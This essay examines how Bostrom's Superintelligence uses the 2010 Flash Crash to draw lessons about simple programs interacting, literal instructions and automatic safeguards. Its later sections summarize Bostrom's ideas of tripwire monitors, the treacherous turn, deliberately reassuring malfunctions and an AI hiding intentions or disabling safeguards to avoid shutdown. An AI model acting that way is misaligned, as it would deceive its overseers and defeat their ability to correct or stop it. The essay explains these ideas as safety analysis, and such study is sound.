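# Nick Bostrom's use of the 2010 Flash Crash in Superintelligence

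## The crash of 6 May 2010 and the official explanation

In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) examines the prospect of machines far more intelligent than humans in virtually every domain, and the dangers they might bring. The first chapter includes a short box on the Flash Crash, the sudden fall and recovery of US share and futures prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. His account follows a joint report by staff of the two federal agencies that regulate futures and the stock market, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

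At 2:42 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, was down more than 300 points from the previous day. Over the next five minutes it lost roughly another 600, leaving it down about 9% on the day. By 3:07 p.m. it had regained most of those 600 points. The companies' actual value is unlikely to have fallen by 5% and recovered within half an hour, so the regulators looked for the cause in how people and programs were trading.

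### Futures, fast traders and liquidity

The steep fall appeared first in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something on a later date at a price set now. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and it trades electronically on an exchange in Chicago. Each contract represents $50 times the index, or about $55,000 in May 2010, and the parties settle gains and losses in cash. CME Group (2010), which operates the exchange, pointed out after the crash that broad price moves usually show up in the E-Mini first because investors can trade index futures in bulk more easily than the alternatives.

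An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall in prices can hedge by selling E-Minis while keeping the shares. If the market then drops, the gain on the futures offsets some of the loss on the shares.

A large sell order is hard to place all at once, because other traders would see it coming and lower their bids, and there might not be enough buyers at a sensible price. Institutions therefore often give the order to a program that splits it into many small ones and releases them over time. The sell algorithm used on 6 May was a program of this kind. Such a program needs a rule for how fast to sell. It can spread the sales evenly over the day, slow down when the price drops, or aim for a fixed share of current trading volume. Bostrom distinguishes programs that merely carry out a human manager's order from those that pursue complicated strategies and adapt to changing conditions.

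High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold what they buy only briefly. They try to profit from tiny price movements, and they put their computers close to the exchange because even the time a signal takes to travel through optical cable matters. Bostrom says they accounted for more than half of the shares traded on US markets. Much of the time they act as go-betweens, buying from someone who wants to sell now and selling moments later to someone who wants to buy. This is useful, but unlike fundamental buyers, who buy because they want to hold, they don't want to keep what they buy.

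Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price much. It depends on the offers waiting in the market. If many traders are ready to buy near the current price, a seller can sell a large amount before having to accept lower bids. Trading volume is the amount that has actually been traded. The two usually rise together, since busy markets tend to have many willing buyers, and volume is much easier to measure. But if two firms trade the same hundred contracts back and forth ten times, they generate a volume of a thousand without adding any buyer who wants to keep the contracts.

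A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when set limits are crossed. The E-Mini's circuit breaker, which CME Group calls stop logic, pauses the market for a few seconds when a temporary shortage of orders could move the price sharply.

### The afternoon, step by step

Protests over Greece's debt crisis had turned violent in Athens the day before the crash, and US share prices had been falling since the morning of 6 May. In their joint report, the regulators described unusually high volatility and thinning liquidity, meaning that prices were swinging more than usual and fewer traders were offering to buy.

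At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. This was the largest one-day net change in any trader's E-Mini position so far that year. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the derivatives trade publication FOW.

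The company set the sell algorithm to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, its target for the next would be 1,800, even if the price had just dropped by 3%. The program completed the whole sale in about twenty minutes.

Three groups bought the first contracts: high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, fundamental buyers, and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-Minis in Chicago while selling shares, or units of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, in the stock market. Their trades spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

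The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought too, and there were few fundamental buyers. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-Mini and the index fund each fell by about 3%. High-frequency firms then began buying from and reselling to each other, which the regulators likened to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in the E-Mini, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

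Under the sell algorithm's 9% rule, resales between fast traders could count as new activity and so prompt more selling at a time when few traders wanted to hold the contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that fast traders pass each contract along ten times before anybody keeps it. One sale by the algorithm then becomes eleven trades, and 9% of eleven is 0.99, so the algorithm can sell about one more contract in the following minute. It could keep up that pace even if there were no other trading in the market, though plenty of other people were trading that afternoon. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the algorithm sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts.

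Most high-frequency firms had systems that paused trading when prices moved too sharply. After the pause, many firms scaled back or withdrew, while some of those that stayed sold more aggressively. Volume was therefore very high even as liquidity fell.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's stop logic halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers took more interest. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb, and the index fund's price followed.

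The prices of individual shares moved more strangely. The Dow reached its low at about 2:47, after the E-Mini had already started to recover. One reason was how brokers handle small investors' orders. They usually send them to firms called internalizers, which fill the orders from their own stock of shares. That afternoon these firms sent most or all of the orders on to the public exchanges, where few buyers remained. Some of the orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that a trading firm posts far from the market and doesn't expect anyone to accept. An order to sell at the best available price will be filled at a penny if that is the only bid left. Shares in some well-known companies traded for a penny, and others traded at $100,000. By 3:00 p.m. firms had had time to check their data and systems, and most shares were back at prices that the regulators thought reflected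 real agreement about their value.

After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from those before the plunge. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in some 300 securities. Existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades allowed this, but the SEC later wrote that the process had not been sufficiently clear or transparent to traders.

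### The investigation and CME Group's objection

The regulators took almost five months to reach this account, and several others circulated in the meantime. One early theory was that somebody had made a "fat finger" error, mistyping an order to sell shares in Procter & Gamble. The timing did not fit, because the company's shares dropped only after the E-Mini had fallen a long way. Others suspected fast traders who flood an exchange with orders and cancel them almost at once, but in early September 2010 the regulators concluded that this had not been a major factor. Still others pointed to faulty price reporting from the New York Stock Exchange. Some of its quotes reached the public feed as much as five minutes late, with time stamps that made them look current. These faults could have led firms to distrust their data and stop trading, but they do not explain why prices fell first in Chicago.

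The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full report to 30 September. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the preliminary findings had already drawn attention to one firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. Waddell & Reed maintained that its trades had not been disruptive. In July 2011 the International Organization of Securities Commissions judged that algorithms and high-frequency trading had clearly contributed to the crash, but noted that firms also used them to manage risk.

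CME Group took a different view of the large sale, and Bostrom's endnote 70 refers readers to the company for another perspective. Its executive chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), had told a Senate committee in May that its markets "functioned properly" on the 6th. CME Group defended the seller in a public statement on 1 October, the day after the full report appeared. It argued that the order was a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and that market sentiment had turned negative well before the selling began. The algorithm had released the order in small quantities that adapted to conditions, and other traders could not see its total size.

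The company also compared the sale with trading in the whole market. Traders exchanged 5.7 million E-Minis that day, and the seller's 75,000 were 1.3% of that total. The seller's share was under 9% over the twenty minutes or so of the sale, and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the market fell fastest. The seller sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

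The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because each is a share of trading volume. If the regulators were right about the hot potato, that volume counts the same contracts many times, and every resale reduced the original seller's share. It would be more useful to compare the seller's contracts with the number that other traders were willing to keep, which total volume does not measure. The figure of less than 5% is also compatible with the regulators' description of the algorithm. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will account for less than 9% of the current minute's whenever volume is rising. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, the program's share is only 4.5%.

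The point about the rally is harder to answer because it fits the regulators' own numbers. If the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it had some 40,000 left to sell. The same program, following the same rule, therefore sold more contracts after the halt than before it, yet prices rose. The sale alone cannot have been enough to push the market down. If it did push prices down, it did so only while buyers were missing. The regulators had not claimed otherwise, since they too said the sale came on a turbulent day when liquidity was already thin. CME Group had an obvious interest in defending its own exchange and a customer that trades there, but its objection leaves open how much of the fall was due to the order and how much to the state of the market at the time.

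## What the box says, and its first two lessons

Bostrom describes the crash near the end of a survey of what artificial intelligence could do when he was writing. The survey covers game-playing programs, speech recognition, machine translation, spam filters and airline scheduling. He writes that nearly all of these systems are narrow, meaning each handles only a limited range of problems, and that no sharp line separates AI from other software. He then turns to finance, where programs search price histories for patterns and news agencies sell feeds in a format that programs can read. He got his figure for high-frequency traders' share of the market privately from TABB Group, a research firm. The box follows, on pages 17 and 18 of the 2014 edition and pages 20 and 21 of the 2016 paperback.

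### A shortened account

In the box, Bostrom summarizes the regulators' account in one paragraph and leaves out some of the participants. Of the three groups that bought the first contracts, he mentions only the high-frequency traders. Without the arbitrageurs and internalizers, he can only attribute the trades at a penny and at $100,000 a share to "spillover effects". He also says that the market had lost a trillion dollars in value at its lowest point.

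His description of the sell algorithm matters more, because the second lesson depends on it. Bostrom writes that the selling rate depended on a measure of liquidity, and later that the algorithm interpreted rising volume as a sign of high liquidity. Strictly speaking, the program only multiplied the previous minute's volume by 0.09. The people who chose that rule may have taken volume for liquidity, but we can't tell from the rule alone. They may simply have wanted to remain a small part of the market, which would fit CME Group's defense of the order. Either way, the rule works well only while volume and the number of willing buyers rise and fall together.

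The retelling also stops mentioning the sell algorithm once the exchange halts trading, so it leaves out everything the algorithm sold while prices were rising. A reader who knows only the box could easily think the loop between the programs was the whole cause of the crash.

### What Bostrom rules out

After telling the story, Bostrom calls it a digression because the programs were "not particularly intelligent or sophisticated" and the threat they created was "fundamentally different" from the one that concerns him in the rest of the book.

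Chapter 8 shows how large the second difference is. Bostrom argues there that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could oppose it, that its final goals need not resemble human values, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and remove threats. None of this applies to the sell algorithm, which only executed its order and could not resist a halt. He writes in the same chapter that the fallout is limited when a weak system malfunctions.

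Bostrom also says, in endnote 71, that he is not arguing against high-frequency trading, which he thinks might normally do good by making markets more liquid and efficient. The note is attached to his sentence about systemic risk, where readers would be most likely to infer such an argument.

Given these limits, the crash cannot be evidence of how likely a superintelligence is to do harm, but it can count against assumptions that people carry over from one technology to the next. Examples are the assumptions that a system is safe if each of its parts is simple and well understood, and that an instruction from competent people will keep producing sensible results. One clear counterexample refutes a general claim like these, even if no intelligent machine is involved. The simplicity of the programs helps, since nobody can blame the trouble on machine intelligence. Whether something similar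 would happen with a far more capable system needs a separate argument.

### Simple programs, complicated effects

The first lesson is that individually simple components can interact to produce complicated and unexpected effects. Bostrom adds that risk can build up in a system as people introduce new elements, and that this risk may not be obvious until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

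Selling a fixed share of trading volume is reasonable for a program, and so is buying contracts and quickly reselling them. Together, the two strategies formed a loop, because the resales added to the volume that the selling algorithm used to calculate its next sales.

A simplified model helps show when the algorithm's selling becomes dangerous. Let *V* be the number of contracts traded each minute in transactions unconnected with the sell algorithm. Each minute, the algorithm sells a number of contracts equal to a share *s* of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, including the first sale, before somebody keeps it. If the algorithm sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is *V* + *kS*, so in the next minute it sells *s*(*V* + *kS*). If *sk* is less than 1, its sales settle at *sV*/(1 − *sk*) a minute. If *sk* is 1 or more,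 its sales keep growing until it runs out of contracts or something interrupts it.

The table uses the real 9% target and an invented 20,000 contracts a minute of other trading.

| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Contracts the algorithm sells per minute once its sales settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,980 |
| 5 | about 3,270 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | sales never settle |

Raising the number of trades per contract from one to five adds about 1,300 contracts a minute to the algorithm's sales, while raising it from five to ten adds almost 15,000. Risk can therefore build up unnoticed, because reselling can increase a good deal with little effect before a further increase has a much larger one. The model exaggerates what could happen in one afternoon, because at ten trades per contract the algorithm's sales would still be climbing toward 18,000 contracts a minute after twenty minutes,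 and many firms in the real market withdrew long before then.

Testing each program alone would miss the problem because *s* describes the sell algorithm, *k* describes everybody else, and the danger depends on the two multiplied together. Suppose the seller tests the algorithm on records of past trading. The volume in the records is fixed, and no trader in them can buy the program's contracts and resell them. The program's own sales therefore never increase the volume it responds to, and it sells a steady 9%. A high-frequency program tested alone would resell quickly and be left holding little, which is what its owner wants. Even a test of both together might look fine if it included plenty of buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, since *k* would then stay low.

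The real crash had more components than these two. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to nervous markets, scarce buyers, the large sale and the arbitrageurs who spread the disruption. Chilton was commenting on work by his own commission's staff, so his statement is not independent confirmation. It fits the first lesson, since it attributes the crash to links between markets and traders. But some of those links ran through worried people, so simple programs did not produce the surprise by themselves.

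Bostrom says the themes of the other two lessons will return later in the book, but he doesn't say so about this one. His central argument concerns a single system that has outstripped its rivals, and interactions among many simple programs play little part in it. He does discuss interaction in chapter 11, where he imagines several competing superintelligences and suggests studying them with game theory, economics and evolutionary theory.

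Box 13 in chapter 14, which models teams racing to build the first superintelligence, is a closer match to the feedback in the crash. In the worst case, the teams are equally capable, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team responds to its rivals' cuts in precautions by cutting its own, until no team takes any. As in the crash, each response makes sense to the party making it and adds to the pressure on the others. But the racing teams consist of people who could see the danger and make a deal, even if Bostrom thinks bargaining or enforcement might be difficult.

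### An assumption that stops holding

Bostrom's second lesson is that smart professionals may base their instructions to a single program on an assumption that seems sensible and normally holds, and the program will keep following those instructions when the assumption is false. His example is the assumption that trading volume is a good measure of liquidity.

An example with invented numbers shows how this does harm. In an ordinary minute, traders exchange 10,000 contracts, and other buyers would take another 1,000 at about the current price and keep them. A program with a 9% target sells 900 contracts in the next minute, and these buyers can absorb them all. Later, fast traders start passing the same contracts back and forth, and volume rises to 30,000 a minute. The program now sells 2,700 a minute. No new buyers have appeared, so only 1,000 of those contracts go to buyers who will keep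 them at about the current price. The other 1,700 go to traders who will try to resell them at once, and the price has to fall until somebody is willing to keep them.

The program's arithmetic is correct, and it is selling exactly 9% of volume. Whoever chose that target would presumably have wanted it to slow down, but the instruction does not cover this case. The actual instruction on 6 May took no account of price. An extra condition, such as a pause whenever the price drops by 2% within five minutes, could have helped, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and the need for it is much easier to see after a crash.

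In the real case, some of the additional volume probably came from resales of contracts the program had sold, so the seller's use of volume as a guide helped make it less reliable.

### From a literal program to a literal superintelligence

Bostrom returns to this theme most directly in chapter 8, where he calls it perverse instantiation. A superintelligence finds a way to satisfy its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. His first example is the goal "Make us smile". The AI paralyzes people's facial muscles into constant smiles, because this achieves the goal more fully than the usual methods. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers. Copying people's minds onto a computer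 and replaying a minute of bliss forever might satisfy that goal even better.

Each amendment blocks the route that the programmers have just noticed. Bostrom therefore takes little comfort when nobody can think of a perverse instantiation of a goal, since a superintelligence might find one that people cannot. He offers these thought experiments as illustrations. They make it plausible that many simple goals have terrible solutions, but do not establish that anybody would build a superintelligence with such a goal.

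Smiling usually goes with happiness, much as high trading volume usually goes with many willing buyers. The link between volume and buyers failed on 6 May because fast traders were reselling to each other. In chapter 8, the usual link fails because the AI becomes more capable. Bostrom describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers and making money. Once it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, that becomes the surest way to reach the same goal. Its earlier good behavior would have given no warning of this, just as months of ordinary trading would have revealed little about how the 9% rule performs when buyers disappear.

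One response is to write better instructions. In chapter 9 Bostrom calls this direct specification, where programmers explicitly define either the rules an AI must follow or the outcome it should pursue. He tests the use of rules with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The rule does not specify how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, or what counts as harm. Human laws are vague too, but legislators can revise them, and judges and juries generally disregard readings that the lawmakers obviously never intended. He thinks people probably cannot write a complex set of rules for a very wide range of situations and get it right the first time.

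Defining an outcome is no easier. An AI built to maximize the balance of pleasure over pain needs a definition of pleasure in computer code. Bostrom warns that if the definition is slightly wrong, the AI might fill the universe with computations that meet the definition but involve no experience.

The sell algorithm had a far smaller task. Its instruction covered one kind of contract for about twenty minutes, and it still left out a case that mattered. This is some reason to doubt that anyone could write adequate rules for a machine acting in the world at large. It is weaker evidence about narrow tasks, which Bostrom considers easier to specify. Institutions often use programs like the sell algorithm, and a single failure is little evidence of how often they go wrong.

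### What the machine understands

The parallel is weakest in what the machine knows. The sell algorithm would have slowed down if it had been given a reliable figure for how many contracts people were willing to keep, and a rule based on that figure. The superintelligence in chapter 8 already has the relevant information. Bostrom anticipates the objection that so intelligent a machine must know that nobody wanted an endless recording of bliss. He replies on page 121: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." Its goal is still to make people happy in the sense that the code defines, so it cares about their intentions only as a means to that end. Its understanding would make the failure more dangerous if it used it to pretend to share those intentions until people could no longer shut it down.

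One could reply that the sell algorithm had no beliefs about liquidity to correct. It looks more like a small perverse instantiation, because it followed its instruction to the letter while defeating part of the instruction's likely purpose. But the program never searched for a way to meet its target. It had only one method, which became harmful when conditions changed.

Bostrom has examples that come closer. Box 9, in chapter 10, describes evolutionary search, in which a computer generates many designs, tests them and produces variations on the best. Researchers used such a search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that seemed indispensable. They first concluded that the successful design should not work. They then found that it used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.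 In another experiment, researchers bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The beetles became less fertile, as one might expect, but they also ate each other more. Both processes met a criterion in unexpected ways, as the superintelligence does in chapter 8, and neither involved any understanding of what the researchers wanted.

To support the remaining claim, that a machine could understand people's wishes and still not act on them, Bostrom relies on the orthogonality thesis from chapter 7. Under this thesis, intelligence and final goals are largely independent. Someone who rejects it can accept his whole account of the sell algorithm and still expect a superintelligence to do what people meant.

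Those who accept it need to make human intentions part of the goal itself. Bostrom sees promise in an approach he calls indirect normativity, in which programmers give the AI a procedure for working out what to value. The AI might, for example, aim to achieve what people would have wished for if they had thought about the matter long and hard. In the box he writes that an algorithm does not care about people's horror at its actions unless it is "a very special kind of algorithm". An AI with this goal would be of that kind, because people's horror would be evidence that it was failing to achieve the goal.

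## Safeguards and correction after the fact

Bostrom's third lesson is that automation helped to end the crash as well as to cause it. He credits the exchange's automatic trading halt, which ran without waiting for human approval because its designers had correctly expected that trouble could develop too fast for people to respond. He concludes that safety functions need to be in place beforehand and run automatically, rather than rely on people supervising the system while it operates. He adds that this theme will be important when he discusses superintelligence.

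### Half a second

CME Group described the moments before the halt in testimony from May 2010. For most of that hour, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer for an E-Mini was 0.25 index points. Then several traders sold 1,100 contracts between them, and the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second. At $50 a point, each contract lost $637.50 in value. The gap between bid and offer widened to 6.5 points, 26 times its usual size. No supervisor could have noticed the fall, judged it abnormal and stopped trading in time.

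When trading resumed five seconds later, the gap was back to 0.25 points, and the price went on to rise by more than 40 points. The pause more likely worked by giving buyers time to return, which was the exchange's stated purpose for it, than by holding back the sell algorithm. The algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so five seconds without trading would have lowered its target by only about 8%.

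A single recovery can't show what would have happened without the halt. The halt also covered only the E-Mini, and the Dow kept falling for another minute and a half. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he says only that automation contributed to the resolution.

People were still responsible for the halt, because they used their judgment in advance to choose its limits and length. Like the sell algorithm, the halt follows a fixed rule that works only in the situations its designers had in mind. The third lesson therefore depends on the kind of foresight that the second lesson gives reason to doubt.

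### A rule that watched the wrong number

Bostrom comes close to discussing this problem in endnote 72, which describes a smaller market scare on 1 August 2012. Faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading company that he does not name, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market for about 45 minutes. According to the endnote, part of the trouble was that nobody had programmed the circuit breaker to halt trading when the number of shares traded became extreme. A rule based only on prices will not stop a program that trades enormous numbers of shares within the price limits.

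Bostrom takes this as an example of how hard it is to foresee every way a plausible rule might go wrong. The circuit breaker in 2012 responded to price but not volume, the reverse of the sell algorithm on 6 May. A second trigger for volume might have stopped Knight's program sooner, but volume also jumps when a company announces important news, and a halt would then shut out people with good reasons to trade.

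Knight's losses also support the third lesson in a way the endnote does not mention. The firm's staff needed about 45 minutes to stop one faulty program, even though it did nothing to resist them.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

A safeguard can also work as its owner intended and make things worse for everyone else. On 6 May, automatic pauses protected high-frequency firms from losses, but each firm that paused left the market with one fewer potential buyer.

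Many small investors had a safeguard too, the stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share once its price drops to a chosen level. In a written statement for NYSE Euronext, the company that ran the New York Stock Exchange, Leibowitz (2010) explained that these orders added more sales to an already weak market. They could also sell shares for much less than investors expected. An investor who owns a share trading at $40 might set a stop-loss at $36, hoping to lose no more than about $4. Once the price reaches $36, the order sells at the best price available. If the only remaining bid is $20, the investor gets $20, and the sale may lower the price enough to trigger someone else's stop-loss.

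The exchanges had different safeguards. In very volatile conditions, the New York Stock Exchange slowed down electronic trading so that specialists on its floor could supply liquidity. Other exchanges could bypass a competitor if they believed its systems were faulty, and electronic exchanges did so that afternoon. The Trade, a publication about institutional trading, reported soon afterwards that many people thought the mismatch had accelerated the selling. The regulators' full report did not support that view. Leibowitz said that some marketplaces had stopped interacting with one another and that this made matters worse, but he was speaking for the exchange that the others had bypassed.

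The E-Mini's halt had an advantage over all of these measures because it stopped all trading in the contract at once. When one firm pauses alone, the others continue trading in a thinner market.

After the crash, US regulators approved a rule called limit up-limit down, which applies on every stock exchange. It sets a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The rule was severely tested on the morning of 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused a worldwide sell-off. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products (funds and similar securities that trade like shares). That is an average of almost four halts per product, so one pause was often not enough to settle the price.

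The halts mattered because trading normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund becomes cheaper than its shares, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. They cannot do this while trading in the fund is halted, and they take a larger risk if some of its shares are halted or have not yet opened. On 24 August the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares by hand, after the scheduled 9:30 start. By 9:45, according to SEC figures that The Trade quoted, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies had reached daily lows at least 10% below the previous day's close. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported SEC chair Mary Jo White's statement that some exchange-traded products appeared to have sold at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

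On 29 December 2015, SEC staff published a research note about the morning's events. The Trade reported the staff's finding that opening procedures and trading rules had made the situation worse, and the law firm Katten pointed out that exchanges lacked a uniform approach.

The halts did not start the disruption, though. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, studied 1,569 exchange-traded funds for the SEC and found that the prices of 302 had moved far enough to trigger a pause. The pauses followed a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal of liquidity, the same combination as on 6 May 2010. They also found that funds with heavy trading relative to their size were less likely to have pauses. The lack of buyers would have lowered some funds' prices even without halts, so it is hard to tell how much of the discounts the halts caused. There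 is better evidence that the halts hampered the recovery.

A similar question comes up when Bostrom discusses using several safeguards for one AI. In chapter 9 he suggests confining an AI physically while also giving it goals that make it unwilling to leave, and he expects multiple independent safety mechanisms to improve the chances of success. How much they improve those chances depends on their independence. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a hundred. If the same events defeat both, they fail together one time in ten, and the second safeguard adds nothing. In August 2015, a single fall in the market set off hundreds of trading halts together, all of them copies of one safeguard.

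### Undoing the damage

After the close on 6 May, people cancelled the trades with the most absurd prices, which no automatic rule had done. Correction after the fact requires much less foresight than a halt, because people can see what went wrong before they choose a remedy.

Cancelling trades was a crude remedy. If a share stood at $40 before the plunge, the 60% threshold voided a sale at $16 but let a sale at $16.50 stand, leaving that seller $23.50 worse off. Cancellation may also discourage buyers when they are needed in a falling market, since a trader who buys at a very low price can't be sure of keeping the bargain. But it reversed the worst trades, because the exchanges had records of every transaction and the authority to void it, and the parties could give back the money and shares.

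Correction after the fact has limits even in a market. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more, and let its trades in the other stocks stand. Knight lost more than $400 million. Most of the people who traded with Knight had done so at fairly ordinary prices, and they had a reasonable claim to keep those trades.

Bostrom reports the cancellations of 6 May but draws no lesson from them, though other parts of his book suggest one. In endnote 11, he names the mathematician Norbert Wiener as an exception to his complaint that the pioneers of AI ignored its risks. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. He concluded that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

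Wiener's phrase combines two problems, speed and irrevocability, which the market cases show separately. The fall on 6 May was too fast for people to stop, but they could reverse some of the damage that evening. Knight's software ran long enough for people to intervene, yet most of its trades were final. An automatic halt works well against speed, but it helps against irrevocable damage only if it acts before the damage happens.

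In chapter 8, Bostrom calls the failure of a superintelligence project malignant if it amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning that it causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. Other projects might fail harmlessly, for instance by running out of money. A malignant failure "eliminates the opportunity to try again", so Bostrom concludes that there can be at most one. He adds that a project would have to get many things right before it could build a machine powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe.

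Regulators improve financial markets largely through trial and error. They wrote a new rule after 2010, saw its faults in 2015 and could revise it. Bostrom argues in chapter 14 that controlling a superintelligence offers few such opportunities, since nobody can gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late. He contrasts this with an imaginary weapon that would give every future war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Delaying the weapon's invention by decades would be valuable because countries could use the time to learn how to avoid war. For superintelligence, he thinks foresight and theoretical insight matter more than accumulated experience.

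Bostrom argues that accidents with weaker AI systems can mislead people about the safety of stronger ones. He imagines driverless trucks and military drones that occasionally kill people by mistake. Engineers investigate and build smarter systems, which make fewer mistakes, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. This is true of those systems, but not of an AI clever enough to behave well only until people can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the treacherous turn. He even suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined the failure would trust the next system they built too much.

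Bostrom's argument depends on his claim that a single AI could gain a lead that nobody could overcome. If progress were gradual, or if several AI systems of similar strength kept one another in check, people might survive serious failures and learn from them, as regulators did after 2010. A reader can accept that a malignant failure would be irreversible and still think it unlikely. But the cancelled trades of 6 May give no reason for confidence either way, since exchanges reversed them using records and powers that the world as a whole does not have.

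### Tripwires

In Bostrom's later chapters, the closest match to the exchange's trading halt is the tripwire. He defines this in chapter 9 as a mechanism that tests an AI, possibly without the AI's knowledge, and shuts it down if it detects signs of dangerous activity. The programmers can then study recordings of what happened, change the AI or its surroundings, or abandon the project.

He describes three things that a tripwire could monitor:

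- **Behavior.** Detectors around a confined AI could catch attempts to send radio signals or reach forbidden computing resources. The programmers could also install what looks like an internet connection but is really a shutdown switch.
- **Ability.** Frequent automatic tests could measure the AI's skills. If it improved unexpectedly fast or came close to a dangerous level, the system would slow down or pause.
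- **Content.** A monitor could look inside the AI for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final goals. The most ambitious version would detect the moment when the AI first forms an intention to deceive. This may be impossible for some neural networks, because people can't read how they store information, and Bostrom thinks that might be a reason not to use them.

Tripwires resemble the E-Mini's halt in that people decide beforehand what counts as danger, and the shutdown does not have to wait for them. Bostrom considers tripwires important during an AI's development, and he advises designers to write down how they expect the AI to behave and set a tripwire for each expectation. He very much doubts that tripwires could restrain a full superintelligence, because people could not be sure that it had no way around them.

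The comparison with the market fails here because an AI might try to defeat its safeguards, which a price spiral cannot do. Some traders may sell early because they expect a halt, but the spiral itself cannot hide from the exchange or disable its computers. An AI whose goals differ from its designers' would have a reason to evade monitoring and disable the safeguards, because a shutdown would keep it from achieving those goals. In chapter 8 Bostrom warns that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realize that people might be watching even its internal workings, and would adjust its thinking accordingly. An exchange whose halt never triggers can conclude that prices stayed within the limits, but a tripwire that never triggers does not show that a superintelligence is safe, because the AI may have found the tripwire.

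Bostrom points out that a tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers switch the AI back on after it shuts down, or make a token change so that the tripwire isn't triggered next time. Trading in the E-Mini resumed after a five-second halt, before anyone had found the cause. This worked because the market's problem was a temporary shortage of buyers, which could ease during the pause. An AI with a dangerous goal would still have that goal when it restarted.

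## How the example has held up since 2014

Bostrom based the box on an official report that was less than four years old when his book came out. Researchers have since sorted the E-Mini's trades by account, studied the seller's own records and tested another explanation that US prosecutors put forward in 2015. The first lesson holds up well in light of this work. The other two are still plausible, but the crash is a less clear example of them than it seemed in 2014.

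### Sixteen fast accounts

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of E-Mini trades from 3 to 6 May 2010 that identified the buying and selling accounts, of which there were more than 15,000. They classified an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it held only small positions compared with the amount it traded. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Because they used only the earlier days to classify accounts, an account's trading during the crash could not affect its classification.

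They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. On the earlier days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in seconds when prices rose and sell in seconds when they fell, while market makers tended to do the opposite. As prices collapsed on 6 May, the market makers' pattern changed, but they found no statistically detectable change in the high-frequency traders' pattern.

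This fits the first lesson better than Bostrom's own telling does. If the study is right, the crash did not require the fast traders' programs to start behaving abnormally, which the box could suggest by describing them passing contracts around and then starting to withdraw. The fast traders and the market makers each kept to their usual limits, which were far too small to absorb the sale. The fast traders' combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never went above 1,500. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than were bought by investors who wanted to hold them.

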